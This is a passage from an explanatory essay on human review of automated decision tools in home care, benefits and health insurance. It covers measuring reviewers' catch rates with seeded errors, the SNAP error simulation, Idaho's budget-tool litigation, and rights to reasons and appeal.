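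A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the plane. They did make mistakes, but much of the public discussion dwelt on those mistakes and neglected the role of automation, which had left the pilots short of practice when they had to take over in an emergency.

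The caseworker with 3.6 minutes per case is in a similar position. If a disabled woman falls because an office wrongly cut her care, the file will show who approved the cut, but probably not how many other cases that caseworker had to get through that day. A doctor who submits 50 denials without opening a file, though, knows that nobody has examined them, and can be partly to blame even if the company designed the process. Blame should depend on what the reviewer could reasonably have found out and changed.

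Fear of blame also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation turns out to be right. If a caseworker overrides the tool and someone is hurt, the mistake looks like theirs alone, whereas a caseworker who follows the tool can say that anyone would have done the same.

### Protections for reviewers

An office that wants honest disagreement should put these protections in writing:

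- **No penalty for disagreement.** Managers shouldn't use the number of overrides in decisions about pay, promotion or discipline. If they question some overrides, they should question acceptances just as often.
- **No agreement targets.** This includes indirect ones, such as keeping nursing stays within 1% of a prediction. A minimum number of overrides would be no better, because reviewers would change correct outputs to reach it.
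- **Access to specialists.** A reviewer should be able to reach a doctor, a lawyer or an analyst who understands the tool while the case is still open. A specialist who replies in three weeks is little use if the reviewer has to decide today.
- **Power to suspend a case.** The reviewer should be able to stop an output from taking effect without first proving it wrong. Existing care or payments continue in the meantime.
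- **A limit on cases.** If the queue exceeds the available hours, managers have to add staff, postpone decisions or send fewer cases through the tool. The file should record the reviewer's caseload that day.

If the office pauses a cut to a woman's home care while a reviewer investigates, she keeps the help she already has. But pausing her first application would leave her without an aide, so the office could grant new applicants provisional help during the review.

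These rules needn't protect lazy or prejudiced reviewers, because the office can still discipline someone who ignores evidence or treats similar people differently. It would have to judge the quality of the decision, and could ask a colleague to decide the same case without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's answer.

### When proper review cancels the savings

The strongest practical objection is cost. Muney told ProPublica that having doctors review every PxDx denial would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. He argued that everyone gains when insurers spend less on administration and unneeded care.

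The office with 10,000 cases needs 42 staff to decide them without a tool, at 30 minutes each. With the tool and a 20-minute check, it needs 28, which saves 14 posts before the cost of the software. A business plan that allows for five reviewers would show a saving of 37 posts, but 23 of those come from leaving out most of the review. The office should compare the cost of the tool with the saving of 14 posts. If it promises the larger saving to the finance ministry first, reviewers will come under pressure to deliver it, as happened with the savings targets behind Australia's Robodebt scheme.

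Sometimes a proper check takes as long as deciding the case from scratch, so the tool saves no time. It may still be worth using if it leads to better decisions, as the risk score seems to have done for Colorado's social workers. But if it neither saves time nor improves decisions, the office shouldn't use it.

This can apply to part of a system, as Cigna's figures show. Muney said that before PxDx, Cigna spent less by paying low-cost claims than by reviewing them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna would therefore have spent less by continuing to pay the claims than by reviewing them properly.

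That is a reason not to automate the denials, but the software could still approve matching claims immediately. It could also return claims with coding errors for correction, as long as the insurer doesn't present this as a doctor's judgement. Medicare and Medicaid already block payment automatically for wrongly coded claims, but their system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

Home care leaves less room for this kind of compromise, because an office can't avoid every difficult decision by granting all the hours people request. If it can afford only five reviewers, it could limit the tool to proposing cuts in 1,800 cases a month and leave everyone else's hours unchanged until someone has time to review them.

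## Measuring whether the review catches errors

An office with enough reviewers still doesn't know whether they catch errors, and its own impression is unreliable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures don't show how many errors the checks found. When the ICO looked into recruitment tools, most employers believed their staff were meaningfully involved, but the evidence indicated otherwise.

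### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats it as a starting point for further investigation, and a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, illustrates why it can't be more than that. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 25% of those cases, compared with about 30% of the cases where the judge didn't see it. The judge agreed with the tool more often when shown its recommendation, but the share of wrong decisions didn't change.

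Whether a review reduces errors depends on two other rates. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. If N is the number of outputs and e the share that are wrong, the number of errors after review is

N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

The first term is the number of wrong outputs that reviewers let through, and the second is the number of correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. Without review there would be Ne errors, so review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

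Suppose a tool proposes 10,000 denials of home care and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong denials and overturn 2% of the correct ones. Wrongful denials fall from 500 to 300, but the reviewers also overturn 190 correct denials, so total errors fall only to 490.

These reviewers changed 390 outputs, an override rate of 3.9%. Someone who overrode 3.9% of the denials at random would catch about 20 of the 500 wrongful ones and leave about 851 errors in total. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these reviewers from someone overriding at random.

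If the tool is more accurate, the same review can add more errors than it removes. If only 2% of the denials were wrong, reviewers with the same two rates would catch 80 of the 200 wrongful denials and overturn 196 correct ones. With the 120 wrongful denials they missed, that makes 316 errors, compared with 200 without review.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The total number of errors is a fair measure only if wrongful denials and wrongful approvals do equal harm. A wrongful denial can leave someone in bed without an aide, while a wrongful approval mostly costs money. In the table, one wrongful denial counts as much as ten wrongful approvals.

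| Review of 10,000 proposed denials | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Cautious reviewers (c = 40%, f = 2%) | 300 | 190 | 490 | 3,190 |
| Reviewers who object more readily (c = 60%, f = 6%) | 200 | 570 | 770 | 2,570 |
| Random overrides (3.9%) | about 480 | about 371 | about 851 | about 5,200 |

The cautious reviewers barely reduce the total number of errors, and the readier ones increase it. When the errors are weighted, both groups help a great deal, and the readier ones help most.

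The two groups are about equally good at telling a wrong denial from a correct one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate this ability from the amount of evidence a person wants before objecting. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. d′ is about 1.8 for both groups and zero for random overrides. The groups differ only in that the one that overrides more readily needs less evidence to object. An office can change how much evidence reviewers require by instructing them, but to raise d′, reviewers need better evidence, more time or more skill.

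*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a reviewer overrides the tool. In this example there are 19 correct denials for every wrong one. If wrongly denying a request were as bad as wrongly granting one, a reviewer should override a denial only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear in a wrong denial as in a correct one. If a wrongful denial is ten times as bad, 1.9 times as likely is enough. Reviewers therefore need to know how much worse a wrongful denial is, or each will apply their own weight. If it is more than 19 times as bad, the office would do less harm by granting all 10,000 requests than by accepting all the denials, so it should ask why the tool proposes denials at all.

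The weight is a policy choice, and officials may not agree on one, but they can still report the weight at which the review starts to help. For the cautious reviewers it is 0.95, so the review is worth having if a wrongful denial is at least as bad as a wrongful approval.

### Planting errors to estimate the catch rate

To calculate c, the office has to know which outputs were wrong. One solution is to mix seeded cases, which are test cases with a known error, in with ordinary cases and see whether reviewers find the error.

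Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of those. When six of the radiologists later read the same images in a test session, they missed only 12% of the cancers. Evans and her colleagues think the main reason is that cancer was rare in the clinic but common in the test session, though the two settings differed in other ways.

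A catch rate measured in a training room is probably too high. An office should instead add test cases slowly to the real queue, so that the error rate barely changes. Adding 60 wrong denials to 10,000 ordinary ones raises the share of wrong outputs only from 5% to about 5.6%.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Two studies of AI systems that review scientific papers suggest that detection depends on the kind of error planted, though human reviewers may differ. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems found more of the planted errors when the errors were more blatant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors, and the seven that no system found all involved missing information. An office can copy errors found in past appeals and investigations, and should include omissions. The test will still lack kinds of error that nobody has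 ever found.

Some good checks are hard to test with invented cases. For example, a reviewer might phone the woman in the file to ask whether her husband still lives with her, but no one can answer if the case is invented. The office needs to either have a colleague play her, or reveal the test when the reviewer dials and count the call separately from a correction.

It should also measure doubts separately from corrections. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. If benefits reviewers disagreed at those rates and acted on every disagreement, they would leave 1,230 errors in the example instead of 500. The review would be worth having only if a wrongful denial were more than about 4.3 times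 as bad as a wrongful approval.

Planting errors also raises ethical problems. A false output must never take effect on a real person, so the software has to block it whatever the reviewer decides. The radiologists gave written consent, the images carried fictitious names, and radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report learned from the system that the case was a test. An office can tell staff that test cases exist without saying which ones. It shouldn't use the results to punish individuals. The tests also take time from people who are waiting. Reviewing 60 cases at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours.

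Mixing test cases into reviewers' work may not improve the review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments that added test images to a screening task. The test images changed how much evidence people wanted before reporting a tumour, but there was no convincing sign that people became better at detecting tumours than under double screening, the usual practice in Australia.

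### How sure a small test can be

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. Roughly, the interval covers the catch rates that fit the result reasonably well, assuming the seeded errors resemble real ones.

With f at 2%, the cautious reviewers need a catch rate above 38% to reduce total errors. The interval includes 38%, so we can't tell from this test whether they do. Testing 240 cases instead of 60 would halve the width of the interval, and narrowing it to two points either side of 40% would take about 2,300 cases. But if a wrongful denial counts ten times as much, the review helps at any catch rate above 3.8%, and 60 cases are enough to show that it does.

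The false override rate needs its own test because it applies to thousands of correct outputs, so a small error in estimating it can greatly change the expected number of wrongful approvals. If reviewers wrongly change 6 of 300 correct denials, the estimate is 2%, but the interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. Across 9,500 correct denials, that range means about 90 to 410 wrongful approvals.

### Finding the errors that were already there

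The office can have a colleague decide the same case blind and a third person settle any disagreement. This is fairly cheap, but it can't reveal a mistake in the file, since everyone relies on it.

An office can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by fully re-investigating a sample of cases. Each month, US states draw a random sample of households that receive food assistance. State auditors then re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. An office could do the same with its denials. It would need to sample both those that reviewers accepted and those that they overturned, because re-investigating only the overturned denials would not reveal the errors that reviewers missed. If 3.1% of the 9,610 accepted denials were wrong, reviewers missed about 300 errors. If reviewers were right in 51% of their overrides, they caught about 200. They would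 then have caught 200 of 500 errors, or 40%.

Sampling accepted denials takes far more work than using seeded cases, but the errors it finds are real. A sample of 500 would contain only about 16 wrongful denials. Even if the office knew the figure for overrides exactly, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 51%, which is roughly as precise as an estimate from 60 seeded cases.

Tracking what happens to people after a decision is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. If a woman loses her morning care and develops pressure sores, the denial was probably wrong, but if she keeps the care and stays well, nobody can tell whether she would have managed without it. Similarly, when a judge detains someone instead of granting bail, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

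Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing a judge the tool's output in randomly chosen cases. The cases with and without the output then contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases a larger share of these people in one group, the judge needlessly imposes bail on a smaller share of them in that group. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

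### When people dispute the right answer

Seeded cases work best where a document establishes the correct answer. Competent assessors may disagree about whether a woman needs 35 or 40 hours of care, because that is partly a judgement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the same problem in hiring, where the provider and the deployer of a system may define a fair outcome differently. It concludes that for now only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has occurred.

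An office can test whether an output influences reviewers even when nobody knows the right number of hours. It can give some reviewers a case with an output of 28 hours, and others the same case with an output of 40 or with none. If the reviewers who saw 28 choose fewer hours than the others, the output influenced them.

Measuring the catch rate requires a right answer for each test case. The office can ask three experienced assessors to decide each case separately, without the tool, and use the cases on which they agree. It should report the disputed cases separately rather than drop them, because the agreed cases are probably easier. Yorke found a similar effect when sorting parliamentary questions with a language model. Keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised the measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed.

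### Other measures and how they mislead

An average catch rate can hide a low rate for one group, and even equal rates can leave one group with more wrongful denials. If 2% of denials are wrong for one group and 10% for another, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors in each, 12 of every 1,000 denials remain wrong in the first group and 60 in the second. The office should therefore report for each group both the share of errors caught and the share of denials that remain wrong.

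According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers to review their automated hiring for bias every month. But one month may not provide enough test cases to measure how well reviewers catch errors for any one group. If 60 seeded errors are split equally among four groups and reviewers catch 6 of the 15 in one group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's catch rate runs from about 20% to 64%. Pooling several months of results or seeding more cases from the groups of concern would narrow it.

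Review time is mainly useful for flagging reviews that were too short for the reviewer to have read the whole file. A long review may only mean that the reviewer took a break. It's better to record which sources the reviewer opened. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for a wrong figure in drafts by another AI. It caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment counted nine lookups as 27 minutes of work and a missed error as ten hours. On those figures, checking every line saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

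High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they catch errors, because agreement is high whenever overrides are rare. Two people who each override 3.9% of outputs at random, without opening a file, would agree on 92.5% of them.

Successful appeals reveal errors, but their number also depends on how many people appeal. If 10% of the 300 people who are still wrongly denied care appeal and win, the office counts 30 successful appeals. If clearer letters lead half of them to appeal and win, it counts 150, although its reviewers are no worse than before. An office that sets a target for fewer successful appeals could meet it by making it harder to appeal.

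### A simulation of food-assistance payments

In November 2026 a simulation applied this kind of arithmetic to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared three ways of choosing what staff should check before a payment goes out. A statistical model can rank cases by risk, an AI tool can flag particular discrepancies in the documents, or an office can combine the two. The errors came from real audits, but no AI tool or reviewer took part. The simulation assumed that:

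- the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags are right;
- a reviewer who checks a correct flag fixes the error 80% of the time, and each flag takes five minutes;
- an ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of fixing whatever is wrong there.

If reviewers check every flag, they correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the visible errors. Errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job that nobody reported, get no flag.

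Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below 6%, risk ranking brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. In jurisdictions where both risk ranking and the combined method succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

| What varied | Combined method: jurisdictions below 6% | AI flags alone: jurisdictions below 6% |
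|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 26 | 19 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 25 | 17 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 27 | 21 |
| Reviewers fix 60% of correctly flagged errors | 24 | 17 |
| Reviewers fix all correctly flagged errors | 27 | 21 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 25 | 14 |
| AI can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |

The results for AI flags alone depended most on which kinds of error the tool could detect. Mishandled flags hurt the combined method more than errors the AI missed, because reviewers could still find a missed error through an ordinary check but never rechecked a flagged case. The cost advantage depended heavily on the assumption that ordinary checks often fail. When they succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, risk ranking cost only 2.8 times as much.

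The combined method remained cheaper in most places under every assumption Chohlas-Wood tried, which is a good reason to run a pilot. But the 80% figure for reviewers is optimistic, because people in experiments have often missed wrong outputs. The simulation also assumes that a false flag takes only five minutes. In a real office, it could lead to a demand for more documents or cause a reviewer to change a correct payment.

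The simulation doesn't measure wrongful denials, since the audits it uses cover only households that receive benefits. The official error rate also counts a dollar underpaid to a family the same as a dollar overpaid. A state could therefore get below 6% while wrongly denying more people.

### Thresholds for retraining, redesign and suspension

An office should decide what results it will accept before it sees any, or it may talk itself into accepting whatever it gets. ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to document the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error, but leaves the numbers to them. These triggers would suit the home-care example:

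| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A few reviewers repeatedly miss errors that most colleagues catch | Retrain them |
| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error | Redesign the screen, the evidence or the time allowed |
| The whole interval for the catch rate is below the agreed minimum | Redesign, and have a second person decide every proposed denial until a new test succeeds |
| One group is left with clearly more wrongful denials than others | Stop proposing denials for that group while looking for the cause |
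| Weighted errors are no lower than when staff decide without the tool, and the tool saves nothing | Suspend the tool |
| One fault affects many people, such as an update that drops a diagnosis | Suspend the tool immediately and reopen the cases |

Retraining is the cheapest response to missed errors, but test results rarely show which reviewers need it. If 28 reviewers share 60 test cases, each sees about two, and a reviewer who misses the errors in both may have been given two hard cases.

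Suppose the office had set a minimum catch rate of 60% for denials of care. A result of 24 out of 60 would clearly fail, since the top of the interval is only 53%. If the minimum had been 50%, the result would be inconclusive. When a result is inconclusive for decisions about someone's body, the office should act as if the review had failed and keep testing. Otherwise, the people denied care would bear the risk that the review had in fact failed.

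Whoever receives the results needs the authority to stop the tool and another way to get the cases decided. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as deciding cases by hand, and on how long it can last. The office should therefore keep enough trained staff for the fallback, even in years when the tool passes every test.

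## Notice, reasons and appeal for the affected person

In the home-care example, the cautious reviewers let 300 of the 500 wrongful denials through. The people who receive those denials are often best placed to find the mistake, because they know facts that the system and the reviewer lack. A woman knows whether her husband still lives with her, and a mother knows whether her adult son can dress himself, even if an assessor concluded otherwise after one visit.

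Affected people can't find every kind of error. Few will report one in their favour, and someone with advanced dementia, like Ethel Jacobs, needs a relative or advocate to notice errors for them. Without seeing which factors the software counted, nobody in Arkansas could have guessed that it left out diabetes.

To make use of what affected people know, an office has to tell them that it used an AI system, give reasons specific enough to dispute, let them add facts, have someone make a fresh decision, and remedy any wrong done to them. These steps depend on one another, because a hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to argue against.

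### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor interviewed the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and entered the answers into a budget tool, which adjusted a fixed starting sum. For one woman, the tool started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes. Participants sued after the state health department reduced budgets in 2011. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, came to cover about 3,600 people.

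The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the department built the tool. The department began with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had missing or unbelievable data, including one budget of $24 million. The software used only 733 records. The department knew it should recalculate the tool every year but hadn't done so, and it had never checked how many people got too little. A manager said lawyers had advised against testing during the lawsuit.

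The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The judge also found fault with almost every step a participant might have taken to correct its errors.

### Reasons that a person can dispute

The department's notices included copies of the assessment form and the budget calculation, but they didn't explain why a budget was lower than the year before. The judge rejected three versions of the notice. In the third, the assessor could tick a box to show that they had "observed or verified" a change, such as an improvement in the participant's ability to dress. An assessor who had relied on someone else's remark could tick the box without recording who had made it, so the participant would have had no idea what to challenge.

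The leading EU case on giving reasons is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in 2025. It began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told the customer that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that the customer had very good credit, the opposite of the assessment the phone company had used.

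The Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must make clear which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

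That last suggestion suits decisions about care. For the woman with multiple sclerosis whose husband moved out in April, a useful letter might read:

> We plan to reduce your care from 40 hours a week to 28. A computer tool proposed this and a caseworker approved it. Our records show that your husband lives with you and helps you for 12 hours a week. If he doesn't, we would not make this reduction. Your care will stay the same while we decide any appeal.

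She can answer this letter with one phone call. If it had cited only her "overall level of assessed need", she would have had to guess what was wrong.

The GDPR gives people a right to the explanation the Court described only when a decision is solely automated under Article 22. If a caseworker had a meaningful part in the decision, the person may be entitled to less information about the tool. The AI Act partly closes this gap. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, even if a human decides. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, people who believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

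Article 86 entitles people to an explanation but not to a new decision, and it wouldn't cover a simple flowchart that falls outside the Act's definition of AI. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right. Article 86's starting date is also unclear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the amendment that postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 also postponed the rules for classifying them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which seems to follow the Act's general starting date of August 2026. Someone who invoked it today could therefore face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk.

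### Trade secrets

Companies that sell scoring tools have an interest in keeping competitors from copying them. The Court of Justice requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that an Austrian law generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

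The Idaho judge reached a similar compromise over a booklet of about 20 pages. Assessors used it to score how well a person did things like asking for food at the table or controlling their bowels during the day. They copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but not copy them, and the department kept it out of appeal hearings because the publisher feared losing sales. The judge pointed out that nobody could prove a scoring error under these restrictions. A confidentiality order could protect the publisher, and participants usually needed only the scoring pages and worksheets.

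Idaho later considered another assessment whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. In 2023 another judge ruled that keeping it from them throughout the process "defies logic", according to a press release from the ACLU of Idaho (2023), which represents the participants. A public body can avoid this dispute by buying only tools that it can disclose to the people it assesses.

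### A chance to add facts, and a fresh decision

Much of US law on hearings about benefits comes from a case about welfare payments in New York City. Before the city stopped someone's payments, a caseworker discussed doubts about their eligibility with them, a supervisor had to agree to stop the payments, and a higher official would review the file on request. The recipient could send that official a written statement but couldn't speak to them. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped.

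In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must receive notice with detailed reasons and a chance to speak, present evidence and question adverse witnesses before their payments stopped. They could bring a lawyer, but the state didn't have to provide one. The majority thought written statements were unrealistic for most recipients, and that speaking in person let them respond to whatever seemed important to the decision-maker. It also refused to rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them.

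The decision-maker had to give reasons, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and have had no part in the decision under review. The last condition matters even more with an automated system, because even a new official may repeat the first decision if they start from the same score. An appeal officer should therefore settle the disputed facts before seeing the score. If the dispute is about the score itself, the officer needs someone who can recalculate it.

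Idaho's hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back to the care manager who made it, but they couldn't change a budget. Before the hearing, a programme manager could raise a budget if the person's "health and safety" required it. No rule defined that phrase, and participants who lost at this stage weren't told why. An earlier procedure let staff reconsider the tool's figure, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered before the department abolished the procedure.

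### Putting things right

A successful appeal should restore what the person lost, as far as possible. New York repaid money it had wrongly withheld, but a woman who missed baths last month cannot get them back. The office also has to correct the record that caused the mistake, or the tool will recommend the same cut next year.

If the mistake came from the tool, other people probably need a remedy too, and that can take years. Idaho's 2016 settlement required a new budget model, public standards and help with appeals, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state planned to introduce the model in June 2022, but the participants' lawyers raised new concerns that spring, according to a paper presented to the Idaho Legislature (2026). In 2024 the court decided to appoint a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the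 process. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, last updated in November 2025, reports that the state still had no fair replacement.

### When care should continue during an appeal

Even if New York's later hearing was fair, it could come too late. Officials were supposed to hold it within ten working days of a request and decide within another twelve, a total of more than four weeks, but they didn't keep to those limits. The majority wrote that stopping aid could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to find food that day is also less able to prepare an appeal.

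Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people who had never qualified, including some who had lied, and would rarely get the money back. The majority accepted that this would cost money but thought the state could limit the expense by holding hearings quickly. It added that a state which continued benefits until the full hearing wouldn't need to hold an earlier one.

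The right to a hearing before payments stop doesn't extend to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government stop disability insurance payments before a hearing, partly because eligibility for them didn't depend on financial need. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

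An office can use a similar calculation to decide whether to continue someone's care during an appeal. If wrongly stopping care does ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing it, as assumed before, continuing it during the appeal does less harm overall when more than one in eleven of the appealed cuts is wrong. For home care or food money, it makes sense to continue support automatically, as Arkansas eventually agreed to do, because the people who most need it may miss a deadline for asking to keep it.

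In Idaho, a court order restored the old budgets and barred further reductions until the department issued proper notices. The department argued that merely calculating a lower budget did not take away anyone's property, but a federal appeals court upheld the order, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The order protected people from wrongful cuts, though it must also have delayed some justified ones.

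Continuing the present arrangement during an appeal doesn't help everyone. A patient refused a new treatment has nothing to continue, a family refused emergency shelter needs somewhere to sleep tonight, and a psychiatric patient held because of a risk score would stay locked up. These people need a proper review before the refusal or detention takes effect, or within hours afterwards if the danger is too immediate to wait. An appeal weeks later can correct the record, but by then a patient's tumour may have grown or the family may have slept in a car.

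### Medicare Advantage appeals

Medicare Advantage insurers, the private plans whose use of algorithms came up earlier, publish some of the best figures on appeals. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials (about 470,000), and 80.7% of the appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least in part. The other 3.6 million or so denials were not appealed.

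Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the figures would show only that at least 9% of all denials were wrong (0.115 × 0.807) and at least 2% were right (0.115 × 0.193). The other 88.5% were not appealed, so the figures don't establish that about 80% of all denials were wrong.

The unchallenged denials probably include a smaller share of mistakes than the appealed ones, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help. But some patients who didn't appeal were too ill to do so or didn't know they could. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because sometimes the original request lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. The patient still waited longer for care in those cases, but improving the request form might have prevented the delay more effectively than improving the review.

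The success rate of appeals depends on the appeal system. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review appeals more carefully. Rates also varied between Medicare Advantage insurers, from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

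The newer figure of 67% covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so the drop from 80.7% doesn't show that first decisions improved. The insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the 2024 figure of 11.5% is still the latest for the share of denials that people appeal.

Idaho's figures have the same problem. Staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, but officials estimated that only 10% to 15% of all participants had budgets that were too low. Both figures could be right if most of the people who asked for reconsideration had budgets that were too low. A low success rate is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeal officers deferred to them.

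### Why people don't appeal

Penny Klossner, an Idaho service coordinator, said that for an appeal someone had to spend hours gathering documents and persuading witnesses to testify, then attend a hearing that usually lasted two to four hours. Most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and none could have prepared a case without a lot of help. In March 2015, 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them.

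The state once paid coordinators to advocate for participants' unmet needs but removed that duty from its rules in 2009. A manager testified that nobody could be paid specifically for time spent on an appeal. When asked how the department made sure that people with no family, guardian or willing volunteer could appeal, the manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

The judge ordered that, before confirming any reduction the tool produced, the department plan for every participant to have a competent representative who had agreed to help. This is a better rule than printing a helpline number on the letter, because the department can't make the cut until it has found someone to argue against it.

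Language barriers are easier to remove than fear of appealing, though it costs the office money to translate the notice, offer an interpreter and accept appeals by phone. Someone who depends on the same office for next year's care may not want to annoy it, and a migrant may worry that a complaint will reach the immigration authorities. People may also be afraid to keep receiving benefits during an appeal if the office can demand the money back when they lose, as US states can in Medicaid. An office that wants to hear about its mistakes could promise not to reclaim the cost of care from anyone who appealed honestly.

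### Refusing an automated assessment

Some people don't want a system to assess them at all. Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so it applies without the person having to invoke it. But where a law authorises the automated decision, the person generally can't opt out. If the tool only advises a caseworker, a person can sometimes object to a public body's use of their data because of their particular situation, but the body can continue if it shows compelling reasons.

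A broader right to refuse the tool would make sense for applications for care or benefits, where the person is asking for help and a caseworker could decide without it. It would make less sense for fraud checks, because people with something to hide would be the most likely to opt out. In child protection, a parent's refusal could also remove a safeguard for the child.

Even where people have the right to refuse an automated assessment, refusing may not be a free choice. Suppose a hospital patient can go home as soon as her care is arranged. The office arranging it offers her a decision tomorrow if she accepts the automated assessment, or in six weeks if she wants a caseworker to decide alone. She will probably accept, but that doesn't show that she trusts the tool. The delay would mostly deter people with urgent needs, so the people a mistake would harm most would be the least able to refuse.

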